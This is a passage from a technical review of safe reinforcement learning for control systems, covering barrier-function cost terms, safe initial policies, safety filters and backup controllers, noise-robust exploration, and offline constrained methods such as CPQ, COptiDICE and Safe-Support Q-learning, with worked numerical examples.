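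All 13 features of the value are polynomials, so the fitted value stays finite at the edge of the lane. The controller is linear in the state, so its response can't grow disproportionately as the car nears the edge. The barrier does change the learned gains, which keep the car in its lane in the simulated run. But the inheritance argument relies on a barrier that becomes infinite at the edge, so it doesn't describe the controller that the car uses.

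After the successful plots, Jha's slides report a "Safety FAILURE during Exploration". The theorems cover the controllers in the sequence, but the data come from the initial controller with noise added, and no theorem covers that combination. The summary slide marks safety in operation as achieved and puts question marks beside exploration and the initial admissible policy. Follow-up work by Kanso, Jha and Theilliol (2024) and by Jha, Marthi and Vamvoudakis addresses both, and the second also adds limits on the input.

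*Safe Q-Learning for Data-Driven Nonlinear Optimal Control With Asymmetric State Constraints* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the admissible start but replaces policy iteration with a form of value iteration. Each round applies one step of the recursion instead of solving for the full cost of a controller. The new estimate for a state and input is the immediate cost plus the lowest current estimate at the next state. This takes less computation per round, but the properties of the intermediate controllers depend on the starting point.

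For the system $x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, the optimal value is about $4.236\,x^2$. If the estimate of this coefficient starts at zero, its successive values are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4.2. The controller for the estimate 0 lets the state double at every step, and the controller for 1 holds the state constant, so neither is admissible. If the estimate instead starts at the true value of the admissible controller $u=-1.5x$, the coefficients are 4.333, 4.25 and 4.238, and every corresponding controller stabilises the system.

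Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their Q-function, which stays bounded and never increases if the initial policy is admissible. Safety then follows by the inheritance argument, which is better suited to discrete time. Their barrier is zero only at the equilibrium, which keeps the total cost finite, and it allows asymmetric limits. The state term in their running cost penalizes the next state instead of the current one, so the penalty depends directly on the input being chosen. They use offline data, which they filter to lie within the safe region.

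Zhao and colleagues' three simulations include a comparison of six running-cost functions, from which they conclude that theirs works best. They also note that earlier papers don't explain how to get a safe, stabilising policy for an unknown nonlinear system from offline data alone. Zhao and colleagues build one with a separate run of value iteration that starts from zero. *Intelligent Safe Optimal Control Towards Koopman Operator-Driven Nonlinear Systems*, a later paper by an overlapping group (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), develops safe value iteration for asymmetric limits on both the state and the input.

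All the tests in these three papers are simulations. A simulation can expose a failure, as Jha's did, but a few successful runs are weak evidence for a guarantee meant to cover every starting state in a region.

### What the barrier costs

A barrier changes the controller's behaviour even where there is no danger. In the scalar example, a barrier with weight $m$ makes the running cost $x^2+u^2-m\log(1-x^2)$. Near the resting point, which is furthest from any edge of the safe set, the barrier is approximately $mx^2$. It therefore acts like a heavier penalty on the state and raises the optimal gain there from $1+\sqrt2$ to $1+\sqrt{2+m}$. Measured by the original cost, the resulting controller is about 1.2 per cent worse in this region for $m=1$ and 25 per cent worse for $m=10$.

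*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) describes its barrier weight as a trade-off between optimality and safety during learning. Others treat this trade-off as a reason to avoid the approach. Satharasi and colleagues, who name Marvi and Kiumarsi's method among their examples, object that overly restrictive safety conditions can keep a system from reaching its stability goals. Ye, Dong and colleagues argue in *ADP-Based Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Systems with Safe Constraints and Disturbances* that extra terms in the cost cannot strictly guarantee the constraints, and that designers set the size of the penalty by experience, without a theory to guide them.

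Ye and colleagues are right about the weight. Their claim about guarantees is too strong for the exact problem, where a steep enough barrier enforces the constraint at any positive weight, but it is fair for fitted controllers such as the linear one in Jha's car. Both groups' alternatives also have difficulties. Satharasi and colleagues make the barrier an additional state variable and penalise its square, so a designer still has to choose a weight for it. They also assume that the dynamics are known except for some parameters.

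Ye and colleagues move the constraint into the improvement step. The new policy must keep the sum of a constraint function's predicted values over several steps at or below zero, where negative values are safe. Predicted values of −1, −1 and 1.5 meet this condition even though the last state is unsafe, so safe states can offset unsafe ones, much as they can under a limit on cumulative cost.

With exact solutions, the designer could easily remove the performance loss by making the barrier's weight tiny, because the barrier would still be infinite at the edge of the permitted region. Interior-point methods in optimisation do this, shrinking the weight step by step until the barrier has almost no effect inside the region. A learner with a fitted value function can't shrink the weight as far. A tiny weight confines the barrier's rise to a narrow strip near the edge, which the data may never have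 entered and smooth features can't reproduce, so the controller responds too late. A wider, gentler barrier reduces performance in the interior but leaves room for errors in the fit.

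## Where does the first safe policy come from, and how does it explore?

The policy iteration in the last section must start from a controller that stabilises the machine and keeps it in the safe set. Sometimes one exists because engineers have run the machine for years. Otherwise someone has to construct one, and most methods for doing so replace the original assumption with another. They require a model of the system, a bound on how sharply its unknown part can change, or a proof that some smaller set of states is safe. Even with a safe first controller, the learner needs varied data, and the noise used to produce it can push the system out of the safe set.

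### A controller from old records and a slope bound

In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty and colleagues compute a first controller from historical data. They write the system as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+G\,\varphi(q_t),$$

where $q$ is a linear combination of the state variables, $B$ and $G$ are known, and $\varphi$ is an unknown nonlinear function. The method never learns $\varphi$ itself. It needs only the function's Lipschitz constant $L$, which is its steepest slope.

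1. Subtract the linear part from each recorded next state to get a value of $\varphi$. A guess will do for $A$, because $\varphi$ then absorbs the error.
2. For every pair of records, compute the slope $|\varphi(q_j)-\varphi(q_k)|/\|q_j-q_k\|$. None of these slopes can exceed $L$.
3. Fit a smooth density to the slopes and take the largest slope at which the density is still above a small threshold. Smoothing spreads the density a little beyond the steepest observed slope, so the estimate $\hat L$ tends to be slightly too high.
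4. Solve a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. It looks for a linear controller $u=Kx$ and a quadratic function of the state that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, whatever $\varphi$ is, as long as its slope stays below $\hat L$.

Underestimating $L$ is more dangerous than overestimating it. Take $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t+\varphi(x_t)$. The controller $u=-2x$ cancels the known part and leaves $x_{t+1}=\varphi(x_t)$, so the state shrinks if $L<1$. If $L=1.2$ but $\hat L=0.8$, the program returns a controller under which the state can grow by 20 per cent or more per step. If the two values are swapped, the program finds no controller, although $u=-2x$ would work. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that a controller computed with an overestimate also works for the true constant.

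The sampling theorem is less reassuring because it shows only that the steepest observed slope approaches $L$ from below. The evidence that the estimate $\hat L$ exceeds $L$ comes from tests on five functions, where it did so in every run.

They also assume that the records cover the region where $\varphi$ is steepest, but data collected cautiously is unlikely to reach it. For example, if $\varphi(q)=q^3$ and the records only cover $|q|\le 0.5$, the steepest slope in the data is at most 0.75, while the slope at $q=1$ is 3.

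On a simulated pendulum, 50 samples gave an estimate of 11.51, compared with a true value of 11.04. This is an easy test because the pendulum hangs downwards and would settle by itself, and even small random starting weights led to a stabilising controller. In a harder test on a simulated 300-megawatt hydroelectric generator, random weights caused instability, while the computed controller settled the system from starting states within 5 per cent of equilibrium.

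Both tests limit only the input. The program handles this limit by also returning an ellipsoid of starting states from which the controller never exceeds the limit. A state that starts in this ellipsoid never leaves it, so the controller also keeps the system in any safe set that contains the ellipsoid. Uncertain nonlinear safety constraints remain future work.

### Copying a predictive controller

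Model predictive control doesn't need a first policy. At each step, it uses a model to plan several steps ahead and applies only the first input of the plan. An earlier method fits the learner's starting weights to the inputs that such a controller chooses, but Vu objects that this requires an explicit model of the machine.

Vu's replacement is a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system by linear equations in a longer list of variables. For example, the system $x_1^+=0.5x_1$, $x_2^+=1.2x_2+x_1^2+u$ is nonlinear, but it becomes linear if we treat $x_1^2$ as a third variable, because $x_1^2$ shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step. Most systems have no short list of variables that makes the equations exactly linear, so the model is usually an approximation.

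Vu assumes that the effect of the input is known and that the stored data vary enough to identify the rest of the model. Errors can enter first through the model and then through the fitted weights. In the last section's system $\dot x=x+u$, the gain must exceed 1 for stability. If the predictive controller has a gain of 1.1 and the fit is 10 per cent too weak, the learner starts with a gain of 0.99 and the state grows. Vu's abstract presents the initialisation as protecting safety and stability, but the claim in the paper's list of contributions, that it improves the probability of stability, is more defensible.

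*Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) also uses offline data, to construct a region of admissible starting weights. It warns that a controller designed to stay within the actuator's limits may still be inadmissible, and it treats starting weights of zero as a choice for simulation only.

### Correcting any policy while it runs

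Instead of looking for a good first controller, a designer can take a poor one and correct its inputs. The last section's $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A control barrier function limits how fast it may fall: quickly deep inside the set, and not at all at the edge. If $u_{\text{req}}$ is the input that the controller requests, the filter solves

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h^\top f+\nabla h^\top g\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha h(x)$$

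at every moment, where $\alpha>0$ sets how fast the system may approach the edge. This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) restates the standard theorem: if $h$ is a valid control barrier function, any Lipschitz continuous controller that always satisfies the constraint keeps the system in the safe set.

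For $\dot x=x+u$ with an edge at $x=1$, let $h=1-x$ and $\alpha=5$. The constraint becomes $-x-u\ge -5(1-x)$, or

$$u\le 5(1-x)-x.$$

At $x=0.9$ the largest permitted input is $-0.4$, so if a half-trained controller outputs $+0.3$, the filter applies $-0.4$ instead. The state still drifts towards the edge, but at 0.5 per second rather than 1.2. After a tenth of a second with the input held constant, the state is at 0.95, whereas $+0.3$ would have taken it to 1.03. At $x=0.5$ the limit is $+2$, so the filter would leave $+0.3$ unchanged.

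Kanso, Jha and Theilliol (2024) add stability to the program. They use a control Lyapunov function $V$, a measure of distance from the resting point that some input can always reduce. In the version on Jha's slides, the learner starts from a randomly generated policy $u_0$, adds exploration noise $e$, and computes a correction $v$:

$$\min_{v,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12\big(\|v\|^2+\ell\,\delta^2\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V\le-\alpha_V(x)+\delta,\qquad \dot B\le\alpha_B(h(x)).$$

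$B$ is again a barrier function, and $\alpha_V$ sets the required rate of settling, including an allowance for noise. The slack $\delta$ relaxes only the stability condition, so safety takes priority if the two conflict.

The slack can make the policy inadmissible. Let $u_0=0$ in the scalar system, take $V=x^2$, require $\dot V\le -x^2$, and ignore noise and the barrier. Close to zero, using slack incurs a smaller penalty than correcting the input, so the state settles at a distance of $1/\sqrt{2\ell}$ from zero, about 0.07 for $\ell=100$. This offset may be acceptable in practice, but the running cost stays positive, so the total cost is infinite. Kanso and colleagues give proofs of safety and stability, and test the method on engine surge and stall and on an unstable nonlinear system.

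The filter needs $f$, $g$ and a valid $h$, and Jha's slides list "Model Based" among the remaining limitations. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) builds barrier constraints from a probabilistic model learned offline. This removes the need for a hand-written model, but the constraints are only as reliable as the learned model's uncertainty estimates.

### Backup controllers

With limited actuators, distance from danger is often not a valid barrier function. The car in the first section was 10 metres from a wall at 12 metres per second, and no permitted input could prevent a collision. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) handles this by simulating backup policies. It assumes known dynamics and one or more such policies, each of which can hold the system indefinitely in a small backup set, such as the states with the car parked. A state is recoverable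 if simulating some backup policy from it for a fixed time keeps the system in the safe set and ends in a backup set. The filter then keeps the system among the recoverable states.

A gentle backup policy makes this region small. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a car at 12 metres per second needs 24 metres to stop, so the filter intervenes 24 metres from the wall, even though full braking would stop the car in 14.4 metres. RLBUS, Rabiee and Safari's algorithm, trains a neural network as an additional backup policy. A state is recoverable if at least one of the backup policies can keep the car safe from there, so a bad network early in training does no harm. As the network learns to brake harder, the car can explore closer to the wall. Near a backup set, the network's output blends into that of the original backup policy, so the car remains stopped.

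The computer checks each simulated path only at intervals, so it adds a safety margin to cover what happens between checks. The formula for this margin gives 0.65 metres for a top speed of 12 metres per second, braking at up to 5 metres per second squared and a check every tenth of a second.

Rabiee and Safari report no violations during training on an inverted pendulum. The guarantee depends on the simulation matching the machine. If a wet road reduces the braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres to stop instead of 14.4, an increase far larger than the margin covers.

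### Noise near the edge

Exploration noise must be strong enough to make the data informative, but strong noise can push the state past the safety limit that the simple filter is meant to enforce. Suppose that in the scalar example the learner adds noise of up to 0.5 to the filtered input. At $x=1$ the filter permits $u=-1$, but the noise can raise this to $-0.5$, and the state then crosses the limit. It can reach 1.1 before the filter's growing correction balances the noise.

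Because the learner generates the exploration noise, it can also apply the safety filter after adding the noise. The barrier condition of Kanso and colleagues does this by including the current noise. This keeps the system inside the safe set but removes much of the variety in the inputs near the boundary. At $x=0.9$, every requested input above $-0.4$ becomes exactly $-0.4$, so the data are least informative in the region where the value function is hardest to fit. Jha's slides put a question mark beside this method's "Exploration Quality". Off-policy learning can still use the corrected inputs, provided the log records the filtered input and not the requested one.

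Jha, Marthi and Vamvoudakis (2026) leave the noise in place and treat it as a disturbance of limited size. They build on input-to-state safety, which *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) formulates for barrier functions. It lets a disturbance push the system beyond the edge, but only by a limited distance. A common form of the condition makes the filter stricter by an extra term:

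$$\nabla h^\top(f+gu)\ \ge\ -\alpha h+\frac{\|\nabla h^\top g\|^2}{\varepsilon(h)}.$$

Noise of size at most $\bar e$ can lower the rate of change of $h$ by up to $\|\nabla h^\top g\|\,\bar e$. Completing the square shows that the extra term compensates for all but $\varepsilon\bar e^2/4$ of this. The system therefore stays in the slightly enlarged set

$$h(x)+\frac{\varepsilon(h(x))\,\bar e^2}{4\alpha}\ \ge\ 0.$$

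A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the enlargement small, but if $\varepsilon$ is constant, the filter is as strict deep inside the set, where there is no danger, as it is at the edge. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses $\varepsilon(h)=\varepsilon_0e^{\lambda h}$, which is small at the edge and large inside. The table compares three filters in the scalar example, with noise of up to 0.5.

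| Filter | Largest input at $x=0.5$ | At $x=0.9$ | At $x=1$ | Furthest state noise can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for noise | 2.00 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 1.10 |
| Constant $\varepsilon=4$ | 1.75 | −0.65 | −1.25 | 1.05 |
| $\varepsilon=4e^{10h}$ | 2.00 | −0.49 | −1.25 | 1.03 |

The tuned filter barely restricts the controller at $x=0.5$, yet it limits the overshoot best. Jha and colleagues propose a new tuning law that is likewise strict near the boundary and relaxed deeper inside. The law allows strong noise and encourages exploration close to the boundary, and their simulations support it.

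Because the noise can push the system into the enlarged set, the designer should place the edge slightly inside the real limit. In the example, an edge at 0.96 keeps the tuned system below 1. The argument also only holds if the noise has a maximum level, which Gaussian noise doesn't. Jha lists noise with a probability distribution among the topics still to be studied.

Actuator limits make exploration even harder. At $x=1$, both noise-aware filters require an input of $-1.25$, so neither has a solution if the actuator can deliver only 1.2 in either direction. The simple filter still has one. Jha and colleagues include input limits in their method. Marthi, Jha and Theilliol address the same conflict with an on-policy algorithm in *On-policy Safe Reinforcement Learning under Input Saturation and State Constraints*.

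In *Safe Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Control Barrier Functions*, Cohen and Belta (2021) explore using a learned model instead of the real system. Their learner estimates the model as the system runs, evaluates it at states the system has not visited, and trains the value function on the results. A separate term, proportional to the gradient of a barrier function, pushes the real system away from the boundary of the safe set regardless of what the learned policy does.

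Separating safety from learning is meant to avoid a weakness in methods that put the barrier in the cost. Those methods use the learned value function as the safety certificate, so safety depends on the learning having converged, and convergence depends on excitation conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

### Starting without a safe policy

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller*, argue that backup controllers are a restrictive assumption and may be hard to design for complex systems. They too add a barrier's gradient directly to the learned input:

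$$u=u_{\text{learned}}-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}R^{-1}g^\top\nabla B.$$

For $B=-\log(1-x^2)$ and $\lambda=R=g=1$, the barrier term's inward push is 4.7 at $x=0.9$, 50 at $x=0.99$ and 500 at $x=0.999$. The learner keeps its weights within fixed bounds, which limits how hard the learned part can push outwards. As $x$ approaches 1, the barrier term therefore exceeds the learned part, however poor the starting weights are.

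The method needs no backup controller, but it does need a known $g$, a start inside the safe set and an actuator strong enough to deliver the barrier's push. The proof also requires inputs that act directly on every state variable. A car's brakes change its speed directly but its position only indirectly, so $g^\top\nabla B$ is zero for a barrier on position alone, and the barrier adds nothing to the input.

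If stability is the only concern, discounting future costs can make an inadmissible starting policy usable. *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (2025) derives a condition on the discount factor for this purpose. In the system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, the state doubles at each step when no input is applied, so the total discounted cost is finite only if the discount factor is below 1/4. At 0.24, however, the optimal policy is $u=-0.75x$, and the state still grows by 25 per cent per step. A discount factor low enough to make the starting policy usable can therefore be too low to produce a stable controller. The data must also be collected safely, whatever the target policy.

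In CMDP work, the available policy may break the cost limit, just as a driver's habits may be unsafe in an unfamiliar vehicle. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, learn from such a baseline without assuming it is safe. Each update of their algorithm, SPACE, first improves the reward, then moves the policy to the nearest point in a region around the baseline, and then to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost limit.

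In the earlier two-action problem, action A has a reward and a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.2. Suppose the baseline plays A 60 per cent of the time and the current policy plays it 15 per cent of the time. The reward step might raise the current policy's share to 25 per cent. If the region extends 30 percentage points from the baseline, the next step raises the share to 30 per cent, the edge of the region, and the last step cuts it to 20 per cent to meet the limit. No policy in the region is safe, because they all play A at least 30 per cent of the time. Over this update, the cost rises from 0.15 to 0.2. SPACE widens the region whenever the cost rises or the reward falls between updates, so that the region eventually includes safe policies.

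Across five control tasks, SPACE averaged a tenth as many constraint violations as earlier methods and 40 per cent more reward. The method is on-policy, and its neural-network version uses a linear approximation of the cost constraint. The convergence proof covers a simplified problem with convex constraint sets. Yang and colleagues remove the need for a safe baseline, but the policies SPACE runs during training can still exceed the cost limit.

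## What can be learned from a fixed dataset, with or without unsafe examples?

If an engineer can't run any new controller on the machine, the learner has only logged data. Offline training needs no exploration noise, but the learner can't try an action to find out whether it is dangerous. Some logs come from a controller that never left the safe set, while others mix safe and unsafe runs and record a cost for every step.

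### When the data never leave the safe set

Lim and colleagues designed Safe-Support Q-learning for data without unsafe states. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state $s'$ by its best action, $\max_a Q(s',a)$. With a safe log, the best-looking action may be one that nobody recorded and whose value the network has guessed. Safe-Support Q-learning therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Its target for $Q(s,a)$ is

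$$y=r+\gamma\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,Q(s',a)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi_b\big)\Big\}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. The weight $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy $\tilde\pi_b$ mixes $\pi_b$ with a small share $\eta$ of uniformly random actions, so every action has positive probability.

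The maximum has a closed form, known as a log-sum-exp:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\tau\ln\sum_a\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a)/\tau}.$$

Suppose that in the next state the behaviour policy takes one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and their values are 1 and 2 respectively. With $\tau=1$, the next state's value is $\ln(0.9e+0.1e^2)\approx 1.16$, slightly more than the behaviour policy's average of 1.1. With $\tau=0.1$, it is about 1.77, much closer to the maximum of 2.

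If every entry of $Q$ changes by at most some amount, the target changes by at most $\gamma$ times that amount. The update therefore has a single fixed point, $Q^*$, and the corresponding policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}.$$

In the example, this policy takes the rarer action 23 per cent of the time with $\tau=1$ and over 99.9 per cent of the time with $\tau=0.1$. Over a whole run, it maximises the discounted reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence at each step.

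The method also has an online form, in which a hand-designed behaviour policy collects all the data and the learned policy never acts during training. The offline form first trains a model to imitate the behaviour policy from the safe log. Both forms finish training the Q-function before constructing the new policy.

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the sum becomes an integral, which the algorithm estimates from a sample of actions drawn from the smoothed behaviour policy. A small sample can miss valuable actions. In the example, ten draws miss the rarer action 35 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 1 instead of 1.16 or 1.77. The algorithm also trains a separate network to approximate the policy formula, using states drawn from a normal distribution instead of from the log, so some of them may lie where the Q-function had no data.

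### Discouraged but not excluded

The odds of choosing one action over another in the learned policy equal the odds in $\tilde\pi_b$ multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in estimated value. A large enough difference can therefore outweigh any penalty.

Suppose a state has two actions and the behaviour policy always takes the same one. With $\eta=0.01$, smoothing gives the unrecorded action a probability of 0.5 per cent. If the network wrongly assigns that action a value that is higher by 1 than the recorded action's, the learned policy takes it 1.3 per cent of the time with $\tau=1$ and 99 per cent of the time with $\tau=0.1$. Even with $\tau=1$, a policy that faces this choice 100 times has a 74 per cent chance of taking the unrecorded action at least once.

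Without smoothing, the formula would give unrecorded actions zero probability. With finitely many actions, the learned policy could then follow only paths that the behaviour policy could have followed, so it would be safe if all those paths were safe. Lim and colleagues add smoothing to keep the divergence well defined, and note that it doesn't affect safety because the unsmoothed policy collects the data. Collecting data this way protects training, but the formula for the policy that the engineer deploys includes the smoothed policy.

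The argument from paths also requires every possible path of the behaviour policy to be safe, including those absent from the log. Suppose a run has three steps, the behaviour policy takes a strenuous action with probability 0.1 at each step, and three strenuous actions in a row break the machine. The behaviour policy then breaks the machine in one run in 1,000, so a log of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no breakage. If the strenuous action looks better by 1 at each step, the learned policy breaks the machine in 1.2 per cent of runs with $\tau=1$ and in over 99 per cent with $\tau=0.1$.

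### A frozen lake and a balancing pole

Lim and colleagues tested Safe-Support Q-learning on two small simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. Both Safe-Support Q-learning and ordinary Q-learning, trained on the same safe data, outperformed the behaviour policy. Safe-Support Q-learning converged faster and its results varied less.

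FrozenLake is an easy test of learning without unsafe examples. Neither method's training data included a fall, so the estimated value of stepping into a hole stayed at its starting value of zero. Zero is also the correct value, because a fall ends the episode without a reward or a penalty. If the table had started at 1, ordinary Q-learning would have given an untried step into a hole the same value as reaching the goal.

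In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Lim and colleagues count any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe, and the episode ends at 12 degrees or after 500 steps. They built behaviour policies from a conventional feedback controller and compared their method, Safe-Support Q-learning, with six others without safety constraints. When the agent could only push left or right, Safe-Support Q-learning reached the best possible score, while most of the others failed or were unstable. It also learned steadily when the agent could apply a continuous force and the behaviour policy imitated the controller directly. At similar scores, the pole usually tilted less with Safe-Support Q-learning than with the other methods, and fewer episodes crossed 9 degrees, although the strict requirement allows none to.

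When the method had to learn the behaviour policy from a safe log in the continuous-force task, it was overly cautious, scored low and estimated values inaccurately. Some of the other methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues attribute the method's poor performance to imperfect imitation of the behaviour policy. This setting is the closest to that of an engineer who has a safe log of a physical machine but no controller.

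In both tasks, staying safe also helps the agent earn reward, since an agent that falls into a hole or drops the pole earns nothing more. The warehouse robot from the first section has a harder problem because its dangerous route earns a reward of 10 and its safe route only 4.

### A game between the learner and the multiplier

If the log includes unsafe runs and their costs, the learner can estimate a policy's expected cost and compare it with a limit. These estimates must be more accurate than estimates of reward. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner can tolerate errors in estimated rewards if it still ranks the actions correctly. Adding 5 to every reward value doesn't change the ranking, but subtracting 5 from every cost value can make a dangerous policy appear to meet the limit.

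The algorithm of Le and colleagues, from the section on coverage, is a repeated game between one player who chooses the policy and another who sets the multiplier $\lambda$. The policy player uses fitted Q iteration, which works like fitted Q evaluation but assumes the best next action instead of the one a given policy would take. Evaluation is easier, with an error bound that grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ for iteration. At $\gamma=0.99$, these factors are 1,000 and a million.

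In the two-action problem from earlier sections, action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward and cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.2. With simple additive steps, $\lambda$ eventually cycles around 1, much as the warehouse robot's multiplier cycled around 3, and the policy player chooses A about once for every four times it chooses B. The average policy over all rounds therefore chooses A 20 per cent of the time, which is optimal.

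The algorithm returns this average as a mixture. At the start of each run, the operator draws one of the past policies at random and follows it to the end. The expected cost meets the limit, but one run in five has five times the permitted cost. For operators who want a single policy, Le and colleagues suggest picking the best one from the mixture, but here the only safe choice is B, which earns no reward.

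Raising the cap on the multiplier from 10 to 100 reduces the possible violation by about a factor of ten, but the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with the square of the cap, and each round requires training a new policy.

In tests on a larger frozen lake, the returned policy always satisfied the limit on falls, and it reached the goal almost as often as an agent trained online without the constraint. In the harder racing test, the learner's only input was 96-by-96-pixel images, and it had about 94,000 recorded steps to train on. It had to limit both braking and distance from the centre of the lane to 75 per cent of an unconstrained agent's levels. After several rounds of excessive braking, the mixture met both limits and drove better than the policy that had collected the data. Fitted Q evaluation also estimated costs more accurately than several popular alternatives, especially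 with high-dimensional states such as images.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended Le and colleagues' method to continuous actions and found that it diverged on all three of their simulated robots. They blame this on errors in the estimated values of actions outside the data.

One remedy is to add a second constraint that keeps the learned policy close to the recorded one, but Xu and colleagues argue that this constraint can conflict with the cost limit when the log contains unsafe behaviour. For example, if A makes up half the logged actions and the learned policy must stay within ten percentage points of that share, it chooses A at least 40 per cent of the time, and its cost is at least twice the limit. In one of their tests, the multipliers for the two constraints rose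 in turn, and reward had little influence on the policy.

Their algorithm, CPQ, replaces the closeness constraint with a penalty that raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. It identifies unfamiliar actions with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each action into a short code and reconstructs the action from that code. Training makes the codes of recorded actions follow a standard normal distribution, so an action counts as unfamiliar if its code falls far outside that distribution. The algorithm increases the penalty until unfamiliar actions have an average estimated cost of 1.5 times the limit.

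CPQ then drops any action with an estimated cost above the limit $d$ when it trains the reward critic:

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\{Q_c(s',a')\le d\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a forbidden action has a value of zero. The policy maximises the same filtered value. Xu and colleagues first tried an ordinary multiplier, but it worked poorly because the extra cost assigned to unfamiliar actions also inflated the estimated cost of similar recorded actions.

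The filter can't produce the coin-tossing policy that is optimal for the warehouse robot. The short aisle has a cost of 2 and the limit is 1, so the filter removes the aisle and the robot always takes the long way, which earns 4 instead of 7. That may be acceptable to an engineer who doesn't want a random policy. A worse problem is that giving forbidden actions a value of zero keeps the policy from choosing them only if safe actions are worth more than zero. The paper assumes non-negative rewards, but if the reward were minus the travel time, the forbidden aisle would be worth zero and the permitted route less than zero, so the policy would choose the aisle.

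Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on simulated walking robots, with motor torque as the cost. It earned more reward within the limit than two methods that combined a multiplier with a closeness constraint. Its cost sometimes fell well below the limit because its detector had misclassified recorded actions as unfamiliar. Half of the two million steps in each log came from a safe policy, already trained to satisfy the same limit. Because the logs recorded costs instead of keeping only the runs that met one particular limit, CPQ could also train for other limits on the same data.

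### Reweighting records

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, starts from the linear programme for occupancy measures and gives each record a weight $w$. It subtracts a penalty, $\alpha$ times the average of a convex function $f(w)$, for moving far from the data. For $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, the best weight has the closed form

$$w=\max\{0,\ 1+e/\alpha\},\qquad e=r-\lambda c+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

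The quantity $e$ measures how much better a step turned out than expected, after subtracting a penalty for its cost. A step that went as expected keeps a weight of 1, and a step that fell short by $\alpha$ or more gets a weight of zero. The formula gives the weights, so the learner only has to find $V$ and $\lambda$, and in the exact problem it can find both by minimising a single convex function. An ordinary actor-critic method has to train a policy, critics and a multiplier that all depend on one another. Once it has $V$ and $\lambda$, COptiDICE gets its policy by weighted imitation, which can fail as described in the section on coverage.

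Constraining the estimated cost was not enough in practice, so COptiDICE constrains a pessimistic estimate instead. It finds the reweighting of the records that maximises the cost, subject to the flow balance and to a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from the original data. For example, if the learned policy matches the recorded one and 20 per cent of independent records have a cost of 1, a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.01$ raises the estimate to about 26 per cent. A related method, CoinDICE, gives a valid confidence bound for large samples if $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ records. COptiDICE takes the weights as given and treats $\epsilon$ as a setting to tune, so its estimate has no stated confidence level.

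Lee and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated small problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the recorded policy had a cost of 0.09, every method that stayed close to the data benefited, although only the pessimistic version kept strictly to the limit. When the recorded policy had a cost of 0.11, policies that stayed close to it were also unsafe, and only the pessimistic version generally met the limit. It earned less reward when data were scarce. In simulated robot tasks, a larger share of unsafe runs in the dataset raised both the reward and the cost of every method.

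Later methods trained more reliably by ignoring part of the gradient, but *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this invalidates the cost estimate. The resulting weight compares how often two policies choose an action in a given state, but no longer accounts for how often they reach that state.

Suppose the recorded warehouse robot enters the short aisle on 10 per cent of its runs and incurs a cost of 2 each time, whatever it does there, so its average cost is 0.2. Under the faulty weights, every policy has an estimated cost of 0.2, even one that always enters the aisle and has a true cost of 2. With a limit of 1, the multiplier falls to zero and the robot takes the aisle on every run.

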